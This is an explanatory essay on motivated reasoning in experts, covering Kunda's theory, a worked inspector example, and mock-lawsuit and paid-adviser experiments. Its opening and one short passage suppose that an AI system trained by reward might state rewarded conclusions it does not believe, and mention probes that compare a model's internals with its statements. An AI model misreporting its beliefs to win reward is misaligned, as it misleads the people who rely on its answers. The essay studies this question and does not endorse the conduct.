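# Motivated reasoning: how incentives produce sincere false beliefs in experts, and whether trained AI systems develop the same fault

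## What motivated reasoning is, and how sincere error differs from lying and indifference

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. The review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) opens with Francis Bacon's remark, from 1620, that a mind which has settled on something makes everything else agree with it. Motivated reasoning matters a good deal in experts, because other people act on their conclusions without being able to check them, and because many experts earn more if the conclusion comes out one way. A similar question now arises about AI systems, many of which are trained by reinforcement learning, a procedure that pushes a system to increase a score called the reward. A system rewarded for certain conclusions might come to believe them, or might only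 learn to state them.

A manufacturer pays an inspector to check its machine parts, and it tends to rehire inspectors who pass them. The inspector signs a certificate for a part that is unsafe. There are four explanations, and the certificate would look the same under all of them.

An inspector who is paid when a part passes might sign off on an unsafe part for any of four reasons. He may have made an honest error, which is a false belief that his interests did not help to produce. For example, his instrument misread, and he would have believed the reading just as readily if a pass had earned him nothing. He may have made a motivated error, in which he believed the part was safe but would have looked harder and concluded something else if a pass had not paid. He may have been indifferent, and signed without caring whether the part was safe. Or he may have lied, and signed while believing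 it was unsafe.

An inspector who makes an honest or motivated error holds a sincere false belief, meaning one he would act on in private, such as by fitting the part to his own car. He is inaccurate but honest, because he says what he believes. Threatening him with penalties for dishonesty will probably achieve little, because he will think the threat is meant for somebody else.

The usual account of indifference comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which first appeared in the journal *Raritan* in 1986, according to Inside Story. Frankfurt argues that a liar must think he knows the truth in order to lead other people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need to. He picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, and hides from his listeners that he doesn't much care whether it is true. What he says may well be true, just as an inspector who approves every part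 without checking will be right about the sound ones.

Frankfurt also distinguishes indifference from carelessness. His example is a woman who tells Wittgenstein that she feels like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein rebukes her because she has no idea how a run-over dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, her fault is that she isn't even trying to get it right, whereas a careless inspector who misreads a dial is at least trying to read it.

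### Kunda's theory

Most later work on motivated error starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which tried to resolve a dispute over whether wishes affect reasoning. Critics in the 1970s had pointed out that every supposed demonstration of wishful thinking could be explained without motives. People who take credit for their successes, for instance, may do so because they had reason to expect success. Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, thought the dispute had continued because nobody had explained how a wish could influence reasoning.

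She begins by distinguishing two kinds of goal. An accuracy goal is the aim of reaching the correct conclusion, whatever it may be, while a directional goal is the aim of reaching a particular conclusion. She proposed that both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. People with an accuracy goal use the ones that seem most appropriate, while those with a directional goal use the ones that seem most likely to produce the answer they want. Her definition of motivation includes any wish or preference about the outcome, so money counts as well as pride. Hutmacher and colleagues add that the two goals can vary separately, so a person may care a great deal about both being right and reaching a particular answer, as conscientious experts with paying clients presumably usually do.

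In Kunda's theory, people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. This gives them what earlier psychologists had called an "illusion of objectivity". They have used real evidence and sound rules of reasoning, but they don't notice that they used only some of them, or that a different wish would have led them to others. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) similarly qualify the saying that people believe what they want to believe, adding that people have to reason their way there.

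An experiment by Kunda and Klein shows that motives can shift people's judgments, but only within limits. Participants expecting to play a history quiz watched another player get a perfect score on some sample questions. Those who expected him to be their partner rated him as better at history than those who expected him to be their opponent. Even the future opponents rated him above average, because they had just seen him answer everything correctly, but they played down his score by judging that the average student was good at such questions too and that luck played a large part. Festinger and Carlsmith found a similar limit when they asked people to rate a dull task on a scale from −5 to 5. One group rated it at about −0.45. Another group, whom the experimenters had first induced to praise the task as exciting and a lot of fun, rated it at 1.35, which was higher but still far less favourable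 than their praise.

If people are limited to conclusions they can justify, expertise may not protect against motivated reasoning, because an expert can think of more justifications. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people assess risk, writes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some studies have found motivated reasoning in expert scientists. Kunda suspected that the wish to be right could even strengthen the bias, because a person who expects a mistake to have serious consequences may work harder on the case for the conclusion they want. She offered this as an intuition, and in 1990 nobody had seriously tested it.

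Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, has since put the idea that wishes shape beliefs into mathematical form. In his model the mind first works out, unconsciously, how probable each hypothesis is given the evidence. It then multiplies those probabilities by what the person stands to gain from accepting a hypothesis if it is true and if it is false:

value of accepting A = (value if A is true × probability of A) + (value if A is false × probability that A is false)

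The hypothesis with the highest total becomes the conscious belief. Suppose that accepting a hypothesis is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, and that its probability is only 0.2. The total is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the alternative is worth only 2, the person believes the first hypothesis even though he unconsciously judges it 80% likely to be false. Rigoli's example of someone with a lot at stake is the head of an oil company considering climate change. The model is theoretical, and Rigoli acknowledges that many researchers still doubt whether motivation affects beliefs at all. The model also allows a large enough reward to outweigh almost any evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the limits that Kunda found, unless the rewards in those experiments were small.

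### How a wish becomes a belief

Four mechanisms do most of the work: selective search, asymmetric scrutiny, early stopping and selective memory.

Search comes first. In the experiment in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people made a choice about what they saw on a screen and could then look again before making a final decision. They spent more of the second look on the option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident in it. As a result, they tended to stick with their original choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters decided what people would see. A choice isn't quite the same as a wish, so this is evidence about the mechanism and only indirectly about motives. Kunda suggests that a wish may affect only which question a person asks. Someone who hopes that a part is safe asks himself "is it safe?", and since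 people generally test an idea by looking for instances that fit it, he looks for signs that the part is safe.

Asymmetric scrutiny means checking unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe what they like, but whether it *compels* them to believe what they don't, a point the online essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* takes up. In the best-known demonstration, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each side largely accepted the study it agreed with and criticized the other for its small sample, its selection of cases or its missing controls. These are all proper complaints, but participants applied them unevenly, depending on whether they liked the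 result.

That experiment has a weakness because the two sides started with different beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe the effect as closer scrutiny of arguments that clash with what a person *already* thinks, which can happen without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. One of Kunda's own studies gives better evidence of motive. Women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women, and heavy coffee drinkers found it less convincing than light drinkers did. Men showed no such gap, although they presumably had the same prior beliefs about coffee. Even among the women, the gap appeared only when the article described the risk as serious, so the people who doubted the article were those with something to lose if it was true.

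Early stopping concerns when a person decides he has seen enough evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and watched to see if it turned green. The psychologists told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The people hoping for green watched it for much longer before accepting the result.

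Bad news is often surprising, and it makes sense to double-check surprising news. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019), designed a task to separate the effect of bad news from the effect of surprise. Participants gathered evidence about which of two states they were in, one that brought mostly gains and one that brought mostly losses. They could not change the state, and they earned more by judging it correctly, so wishful thinking could only cost them money. They still needed a smaller share of supporting evidence to conclude that they were in the good state than in the bad one, and they stopped gathering evidence sooner when they concluded that they were in the good state.

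The evidence is thinnest for biased memory search, and Kunda herself called the case for it "by no means ironclad". She and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked to recall their own behaviour, people in the introversion group came up with introverted memories sooner and more quickly. The speed is some evidence that they weren't merely trying to make a good impression, because people can choose which memories to report more easily than they can control how fast those memories come to mind.

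Telling people to be objective did nothing to correct their verdicts on the capital punishment studies, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way removed the bias. It seems they were willing to be fair but hadn't noticed their bias.

### An inspector who never lies

The mechanisms look mild one at a time. A worked example shows what they do in combination.

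Suppose that one part in five is unsafe, and that the inspector's test is right 80% of the time for both safe and unsafe parts, with each test independent of the one before. He tests each part up to three times, passing it at the first "safe" reading and rejecting it only if all three readings are "unsafe".

With a single test he would pass 20% of the unsafe parts. Under his rule an unsafe part fails only if the test gets it right three times running, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The other 48.8% of unsafe parts pass. For 1,000 parts, of which 200 are unsafe, the results to the nearest whole part are these:

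| Part passes on | Unsafe parts | Sound parts | Chance that such a part is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 40 | 640 | 6% |
| Second test | 32 | 128 | 20% |
| Third test | 26 | 26 | 50% |
| Any test | 98 | 794 | 11% |

The inspector believes that a part he has passed has a 6% chance of being unsafe. That is correct for a part that passes a single test, which is how he thinks of every part he passes. In fact, about 11% of the parts he passes are unsafe.

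The table shows where his belief goes wrong. One bad reading and one good reading cancel out, so a part that passes on the second test is as likely to be unsafe as it was before any testing. A part that passes on the third test has two bad readings against one good one, and is as likely to be unsafe as sound. If he counted every reading, his beliefs would be correct however many times he tested, so retesting is harmless in itself. Testing every part three times and going with the majority would reduce the unsafe share of passed parts to about 3%. The harm comes from combining asymmetric scrutiny (retesting only the parts that fail), early stopping (ending the tests at the first good reading) and selective memory (leaving the bad readings out of the count).

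He also has the kind of justification that Kunda's theory requires. Instruments make mistakes, so it is reasonable to recheck a bad reading. A dispassionate observer would probably agree, and might not think to ask why he doesn't recheck good readings too. The rule even does some good, since a single test would reject 160 of the 800 sound parts and his rule rejects about six. When he tells the manufacturer's customers that the part tested safe, that the test is right four times in five and that he double-checks bad results, each statement is true.

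The inspector didn't know that his certificates were worth less than he thought, but he could have found out with ten minutes of arithmetic, and he had a reason not to do it. This is why motivated error is hard to classify as either a mistake or indifference. Frankfurt's bullshitter pays no attention to the facts, whereas the inspector looks closely at every reading and would be upset to learn that he had misread one. But he has never asked whether his rule leads to the truth, and on that question he is like the woman who said she felt like a run-over dog: he isn't trying to get it right. An inspector who has never had occasion to doubt his rule has made something close to an honest mistake, while one who changes the subject whenever a colleague brings it up is closer to not caring whether it is right.

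In *Skepticism Motivated*, the philosophers Carter and McKenna ask whether beliefs that come from motivated reasoning can be justified or amount to knowledge. The inspector is right about 89% of the parts he passes, but it is hard to say whether he knows that any one of them is safe.

### Why sincerity and causation need separate evidence

The inspector's belief is a motivated error only if he sincerely holds it and the incentive caused it. Either condition can hold without the other. If he learned his rule from a badly written manual before any manufacturer hired him, he is sincere, but his fee did not cause the error. If he knows the 11% figure and certifies 6% to keep the contract, the fee caused the false statement, but he doesn't believe it.

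Evidence that a belief is sincere is therefore often no evidence that an incentive produced it, and vice versa. Figures showing that better-paid inspectors pass more parts don't show whether the inspectors believe the parts are sound. An inspector who fits the parts to his own car shows that he believes they are sound, but not why he believes it. Comparisons between people who already differed are weak evidence even that the incentive had an effect. Smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but as Kunda observes, they may have thought smoking less dangerous before they read it. Similarly, a manufacturer may have sought out an inspector who was already lenient.

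One test of sincerity is to pay for accuracy in private. Suppose the inspector is offered a large sum for the correct share of unsafe parts among those he passed, and the manufacturer will never hear his answer. A liar now has good reason to give the figure he believes. An indifferent inspector has no settled figure and will start looking for one, while a sincere one repeats 6%. The timing of the offer matters. Kunda reports a finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. So a payment offered after the evidence is a fairly reliable way to find out what somebody believes, while one offered before may change what he comes to believe.

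Another test is to look at what experts do with their own money. Someone who stakes his savings on a claim he makes at work probably believes it, and researchers can observe this without running an experiment. But people buy things for many reasons, so researchers have to compare these experts with similar people who made no such claims.

An AI system has no money of its own at stake, but its "belief" can mean what it consistently answers, represents and acts on when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer. Researchers can also test a model in a way they can't test a human expert. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity, and then compare the result with what the model states.

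Varying when people learn of an incentive can help distinguish motivated reasoning from lying. For example, an experimenter could tell some inspectors about a bonus for passes before they look at the readings, and tell others only afterwards. The bonus can affect how inspectors search for and scrutinise evidence only if they know about it at the time. If the early group's estimates tilt towards a pass and the late group's do not, the bonus probably changed how people read the evidence. If both groups tilt equally, they are more likely to be misreporting their estimates. This inference isn't certain, because learning of the bonus late can still affect how inspectors remember the readings.

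The strongest test of causation alone is to assign the incentive at random. Kunda relied most on experiments of this kind, such as the history quiz, because random assignment cannot systematically give one group different prior beliefs from the other. Without it, critics can always object that apparent bias is rational updating by people who started with different beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues, writing 35 years after Kunda's paper, still list how to tell whether a given judgment is a product of motivated reasoning among the field's open problems.

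## Plaintiffs and defendants who read the same case file

Between 1993 and 1997, the economists George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and Colin Camerer and the legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff worked in varying combinations on experiments that randomly assigned people a stake in an outcome and then asked them for a forecast.

Pairs of students played the two parties in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, which the researchers had abridged from a real case in Texas. A Texas judge had read the same material and set the award at $30,560, but the students did not know the amount. Before negotiating, each student wrote down what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair and guessed the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a one-dollar bonus, according to Autor's (2006) lecture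 slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both sides made a sealed offer, and if the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If they never settled, the defendant paid the plaintiff the judge's award, and each side's fees came to $25,000. The defendant began with ten real dollars, which stood for the $100,000. After a failed negotiation, he kept $4.44, the plaintiff got 56 cents, and the other $5 went to fees.

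*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in earlier experiments the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants', even though each student knew that the other side had read the same pages. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. In the paper's own experiment, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 among the 39 pairs that settled, and by $41,800 among the ten that did not.

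The gap in forecasts doesn't fully explain these failures to settle. If negotiations fail, a plaintiff who expects an award of P expects to end up with P − $25,000, and a defendant who expects an award of D expects to pay D + $25,000. At the outset, there is a settlement that both prefer to failure as long as P exceeds D by less than $50,000, so a pair whose forecasts were $41,800 apart could still have made a deal.

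Some of these students were presumably just bargaining hard, but fairness probably mattered too. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) discusses the 1993 experiment and reports that the students' roles had an even larger effect on their idea of a fair settlement than on their guesses about the judge. Somebody who thinks an offer is unfair may turn it down even when accepting it would leave them better off. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had already found that negotiators' judgments of fairness favoured their own side, in a bargaining task where failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.

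### Learning the role after reading the file

Biased guesses and failed settlements might be linked only because combative people both guess in their own favour and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) tested whether the bias itself causes settlements to fail by varying when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they opened the case file, while others learned it just before they negotiated, after they had read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair.

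The students who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias, but the design guarantees this, since they made their guesses before they had a side to favour. The better evidence is that they settled more easily. If a new role could distort a finished judgment as readily as it distorts someone's reading, these students should have got stuck about as often as the others. As Autor states the hypothesis, it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it. He also notes that after allowing for differences in perceptions, when students learned their role no longer seems to matter for settlement, which fits the idea that timing works by changing what people believe.

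So the bias seems to enter while people read and weigh the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of the whole series, also concludes that it comes from selective evaluation of information. But the students who learned their role late had already written down a figure, and writing it down may have made them stick to it. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a third group that read the file, then learned their roles, and only then guessed.

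In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and described their results as largely in line with the original.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Telling people which side they are on only after they have read the file is not much use as a remedy, because people who have been in a crash know their side from the start. In 1997 Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested a remedy that a court could ask for. They used the same lawsuit with 98 MBA students at the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania, who formed 49 pairs and earned points towards their grade in a negotiation class. After the students had read the file, the researchers gave 23 of the pairs a note saying that disputants don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. They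 asked each student in those pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | 26 control pairs | 23 pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The 35% is only nine pairs, and the 4% is one. The $4,676 is also imprecise, with a standard error of $6,091, so the true gap could be zero or as much as about $17,000. Still, the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.02). Among the students who listed weaknesses, the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to give the higher guess.

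Writing the list was probably what helped, much as imagining the opposite result had helped in the capital punishment experiment. The note also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, so students could have adjusted their guesses without thinking about the case. But in an earlier experiment the researchers had told disputants about the bias, and this reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. The students expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

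The remedy's success is also some evidence that the biased guesses were sincere. A plaintiff who privately expected $30,000 and wrote down $50,000 for show would already have known that his case had weaknesses, so listing them on a sheet the other side never saw shouldn't have made him much more willing to settle.

Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would narrow the gap as well. A litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly and keep getting less than he expected, and even then he might decide that the judges were unfair. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate predictions, since the two sides can agree on a wrong figure, but agreement may be enough to avoid a trial.

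### Teachers' pay in Pennsylvania

Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang looked for the same bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides appeal to what comparable districts pay, but they have to decide which districts are comparable. A union can make its demand look modest by picking better-paid neighbours, and a board can do the reverse. The researchers asked representatives of both sides which districts they regarded as comparable. The answers showed a self-serving bias, which was related to whether negotiations broke down.

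This shows that the pattern isn't confined to students playing for a few dollars. The limitations that Autor lists suggest it is much weaker evidence about sincerity and cause. The representatives may have answered strategically, giving the researchers the same list they gave the other side. And since nobody assigned them to a side at random, some third factor might explain both the lists and the strikes. For example, a history of bad relations in a district might have led to both stubborn negotiators and frequent strikes.

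### Can people diverge rationally?

Tappin and co-authors, Druckman and McGrath, and Little have raised an objection that applies to much of the evidence for motivated reasoning. People who start with different beliefs or trust different sources can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If so, disagreement that lines up with people's interests doesn't show that those interests distorted their reasoning.

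The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a witness testifies that a driver was at fault. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, says that

odds after hearing the witness = odds before × (chance of this testimony if the driver was at fault ÷ chance of it if he wasn't)

Three jurors each start out 50% sure that the driver was at fault. The first thinks the witness would testify this way 80% of the time if the driver was at fault and 20% of the time if he wasn't. The ratio is 4, so she becomes 80% sure. The second believes the witness is a friend of the motorcyclist and would say the same thing either way. His ratio is 1, so he stays at 50%. The third suspects that lawyers mostly call friends when they have nothing better, and puts the two chances at 30% and 60%. Her ratio is one half, so she drops to 33%. The first and third jurors moved in opposite directions after hearing the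 same testimony, though neither made a mistake in reasoning or needed to want a particular verdict.

The objection is a strong one against some classic studies. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their colleges, and each group counted fewer infractions by its own team than the other group did. The students may have been biased, but they may also have arrived with different beliefs about which players were dirty and reasonably used those beliefs to interpret unclear moments.

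That argument is much weaker against the accident suit. Each student's guess depends on what he believed beforehand, whom he trusts, and the file. Everyone reads the same file, and random assignment makes prior beliefs and trust the same *on average* for plaintiffs and defendants. So if all the students update rationally, individual pairs can still disagree, sometimes by a lot, but plaintiffs and defendants should guess the same on average, and the higher guess should come from the defendant about as often as from the plaintiff. This happened among the students who listed weaknesses but not in the control group.

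The reply also depends on the role carrying no information about the case, as when a student is assigned the plaintiff's role by lot. In a real lawsuit, the role usually does carry information. People with hopeless claims tend not to sue, so being a plaintiff gives someone some reason to think well of her case. Practising lawyers predict outcomes that favour their own clients, but they also have some choice about which side to work for, as Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*.

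Landeo (2009), in *Tort Reform, Disputes and Belief Formation*, also measured beliefs before anyone had a role. Participants answered general questions, such as how much firms care about safety and how credible witnesses are in lawsuits. They then took sides in a product liability case, bargained for money, and answered the general questions again. Plaintiffs' beliefs about whether the firm had been negligent shifted in a way that depended on their role. Landeo points out that this violates Bayes' rule when both sides have the same information. Participants' general beliefs also shifted into line with the positions they had taken in the bargaining.

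I think this second shift is a problem for the objection itself, at least outside the laboratory.

A legal dispute may itself make plaintiffs distrust firms more than defendants do. A researcher who surveyed real litigants afterward might assume that this difference existed before the dispute, and conclude that it made the two sides' different judgments of the case rational.

### Whether money or the role does the work

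If roles are assigned at random and the two sides' predictions differ systematically, the role must have caused an error on at least one side. Spamann's reasoning is that the true probability of an outcome is the same for both sides, so they can't both be right. But we can't tell from the difference which side was wrong, or how many people were. In the accident suit, perhaps only the plaintiffs were biased, or perhaps a minority on each side were badly biased and everyone else was unbiased.

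These results also don't show that money caused the bias. Students who played the plaintiff had a financial stake in a high award, but they also had a character to identify with and an argument to prepare. Two later experiments removed the financial stake and found a similar bias.

In Spamann's study, 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading in groups of three, one for the government, one for the defendant and one as the judge. Afterwards they predicted, anonymously, who would win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. In most semesters the students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less, and they had just heard the best case the other side could make. Reminding some of them that they were now neutral observers had no detectable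 effect on their predictions, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

Engel and Glöckner had 149 students in Bonn act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case and sketch a pleading. The students learned only after they had finished that they would earn €5 for correctly predicting how a real court had decided the case. By then they had nothing to gain from favouring their old side, but 64% of the prosecution interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns. In a second experiment, with 92 students, the prize was €100, paid out one time in ten, and the figures were 56% and 40%. Neither result is statistically strong. The first passes the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test. The second narrowly misses the threshold even on a one-sided test, but passes if one excludes seven students whose own verdict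 differed from the one they predicted.

If the effect is real, it is good evidence of sincerity. The original experiments offered at most a dollar for accuracy when ten dollars were at stake in the negotiation, so a sceptic could say that students were still playing their role. That objection is weaker for people who have left the role and are paid only for being right. The experimenters also had the students rate similar pieces of evidence twice, first in unrelated everyday stories before the case and again at the end. By then, both groups rated the evidence against their side lower, while their ratings of the evidence for it barely changed. In the statistical analysis, these changes accounted for the whole effect of the role on predictions, whereas differences in which pages the students looked up did not.

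Engel and Glöckner take this as evidence against motivated reasoning, which they would expect to disappear once the motive does. They prefer the explanation that the mind automatically adjusts the evidence until it forms a coherent story, and the role only determines which story. But a motive that affects how someone reads the evidence could well produce a belief that outlasts it. Someone who has discounted the inconvenient facts doesn't give them full weight again when offered €100. Engel and Glöckner also describe unpublished experiments by Dan Simon and colleagues in which being assigned a side made people want that side to win, and those who wanted it more were more biased. So wanting their side to win may well have biased the participants in Bonn, even though nobody had paid them to favor it.

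There is also an economic explanation, that the bias exists because it helps people bargain. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) treats the belief gap between students in a court-case negotiation as consistent with this idea. A plaintiff who really believes he will win $50,000 can hold out for more than one who is bluffing. Pairs who failed to settle lost money to legal fees, but this doesn't refute the explanation, since a bias can cost the pair money while helping its more stubborn member. The explanation addresses why people might have such a bias, and is compatible with the bias being sincere.

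Everyone who had the plaintiff's role in the accident suit also had the plaintiff's financial stake, so the effect of the money can't be separated from the effect of the role. This is the main gap in the evidence when it is applied to experts who are paid for their conclusions. To isolate the effect of money, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same task and vary only what they earn from the answer.

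## Paid advisers who learn of their commission before or after they judge

Experiments with paid advisers isolate the effect of money better than the mock lawsuits do, because an adviser has no side to argue for and no opponent. The commission is the adviser's only reason to favour one answer.

In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and were paid a commission that depended on their recommendation. Advisers who learned of the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned of it afterwards. Both groups knew about the commission when they made their recommendation, so the difference must come from when they learned of it, as with the students in the mock lawsuits who learned their role late. The paper concludes that self-deception lets advisers favour themselves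 and still feel ethical.

Two of those researchers later ran a similar game with several thousand people, reported in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023). Each product is an urn of five balls, and the client is paid the amount written on one ball drawn from the urn he picks. Product A has three $2 balls and two $0 balls. A coin toss decides whether product B has four $2 balls or only two. The adviser sees one ball drawn from B and earns 15 cents for recommending the product that carries the commission. Clients saw only the recommendation, and 84% followed it.

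Before the draw, both products are worth $1.20 on average. A $0 ball is three times as likely to come from the bad version of B as from the good one, so it raises the chance that B is bad from 50% to 75% and lowers B's value to $1.00. An adviser with a commission on B then has to choose between earning 15 cents and recommending A, which is worth 20 cents more to his client. A $2 ball raises B's value to about $1.33, which creates the same conflict for an adviser with a commission on A.

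In an experiment with 299 advisers, chance decided whether an adviser saw the commission or the ball first. These are the shares who recommended the product that paid them:

| | Saw the commission first | Saw the ball first |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and commission favoured different products | 79% | 62% |
| Ball and commission favoured the same product | 89% | 86% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), though the true gap could plausibly be between about 6 and 28 points.

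The commission clearly affected the advice. When it agreed with the ball, only 11% to 14% of advisers went against both, so carelessness can't explain why 62% or more went against the ball when they were paid to. But most of this bias didn't depend on when advisers learned of the commission. Most of those who looked at the ball first still made the paid recommendation, and presumably many of them were lying or didn't care. Seeing the commission first accounts for about 17 of every 79 paid recommendations, or roughly a fifth.

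### Why the order shouldn't matter to a liar

A plain liar ends up knowing both what the ball showed and what he will earn, so he should give the same advice whichever he learns first. An adviser who would never mislead anyone should also give the same advice in either order. If the order changes what people recommend, at least some of them must fit neither description.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia describe what that might be with a model adapted from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In simplified form:

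value of the paid recommendation = commission − (guilt × probability that the ball favoured the other product)

Suppose an adviser is offered a 15-cent commission and would feel 20 cents' worth of guilt about knowingly giving bad advice. If he noticed that the ball favoured the other product, he is certain that recommending the commissioned one would be bad advice. Doing so is worth 15 − 20 = −5 cents to him, so he gives honest advice. If he barely noticed the ball and thinks it equally likely to have favoured either product, his expected guilt is only 10 cents. The recommendation is then worth 15 − 10 = 5 cents, so he takes the commission. The model assumes that people pay more attention to whatever they see first, so advisers who see the commission first are more likely to end up unsure about the ball.

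This also suggests an explanation without self-deception. Perhaps the commission distracts people, and those who missed the ball have less to feel guilty about. The bottom row of the table doesn't rule this out, because a distracted adviser would recommend the paid product there too. A more informative test showed the ball and the commission on the same screen, and advisers behaved much like those who saw the commission first. So the commission doesn't have to come first to bias the advice, and seeing the ball before knowing what they will earn seems to protect people. But a commission on the same screen could also be distracting.

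Guilt could also explain the result. An adviser who has already judged A better has to contradict himself to recommend B, and that may feel more like lying than recommending B without having formed a view. On this account, learning of the commission early helps advisers avoid forming an honest opinion, which is closer to indifference than to sincere error.

### Advisers who choose what to see first

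In their main experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked 5,908 advisers whether they preferred to see the commission or the ball first, then used a lottery to give three-quarters of them the order they chose. When the choice was free, 55% of ordinary online participants asked to see the commission first, as did 45% of a group who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, a third of what they stood to earn, 41% still chose it. When seeing the ball first cost 5 cents, 30% chose to pay.

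A plain liar has no reason to pay for either order. Some advisers may just have been curious about their commission, which could also explain why only 13% paid to see it first when it was a single cent. To remove curiosity as a motive, the researchers asked other people to choose the order for an adviser without ever learning what the adviser saw. They were more likely to show the adviser the ball first if they earned money from good advice than if they earned it when the adviser took the commission. So at least some people understand that the order affects the advice.

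The lottery also allows comparisons between advisers who wanted the same order. Those who asked to see the commission first recommended the paid option about 10 percentage points more often when they got that order than when they had to look at the ball first. Among those who asked to see the ball first, getting that order reduced paid recommendations by about 9 percentage points. Choosing the more tempting order didn't stop it from influencing advisers' recommendations, although philosophers such as Alfred Mele have argued that a person who sets out to deceive himself will see through his own plan.

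It is much less clear that the order changed what advisers *believed*. After making their recommendation, advisers estimated the chance that B was the bad version, and earned 15 cents if they chose the right ten-point range. They also gave an exact figure, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia measured how far it moved on a scale where 0 means ignoring the ball and 1 means updating as Bayes' rule requires. Among advisers who got their preferred order, the average was 0.38 when the ball agreed with the commission and 0.31 when it didn't. The difference is statistically significant and self-serving, but small. After a $0 ball, the correct answer is 75%, and the two scores correspond to answers of about 60% and 58%. Recommending B makes sense for the client only if the chance that it is bad is below 50%, so a two-point shift wouldn't change many honest recommendations, unless a minority of advisers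 shifted much more than the average.

The most direct comparison of the two orders gives even less support to self-deception. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, the response to an unwelcome ball was 0.27 if they saw the commission first and 0.30 if they saw the ball first. Among those who wanted to see the ball first, it was 0.35 if they saw the ball first and 0.33 if they saw the commission first. Differences this small could easily be chance. The order changed people's advice by 9 or 10 points without detectably changing their stated beliefs about the product.

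The advisers may have deceived themselves about something else that the researchers didn't measure, such as whether it was wrong to take the commission. Or they may have known that B was probably worse and found that easier to ignore. The experiments are strong evidence that a commission biases advice more when people know about it while they judge, but weaker evidence that the advisers sincerely believed their advice.

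### After the commission ends

An adviser's choices for himself are a better clue to his beliefs. In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche paid advisers a one-off bonus to recommend a lottery so risky that only people who enjoy risk should choose it. The advisers then chose an option for themselves and advised a new client, with no bonus for either. They chose the risky lottery, and recommended it again, up to six times more often than advisers who had never been offered the bonus.

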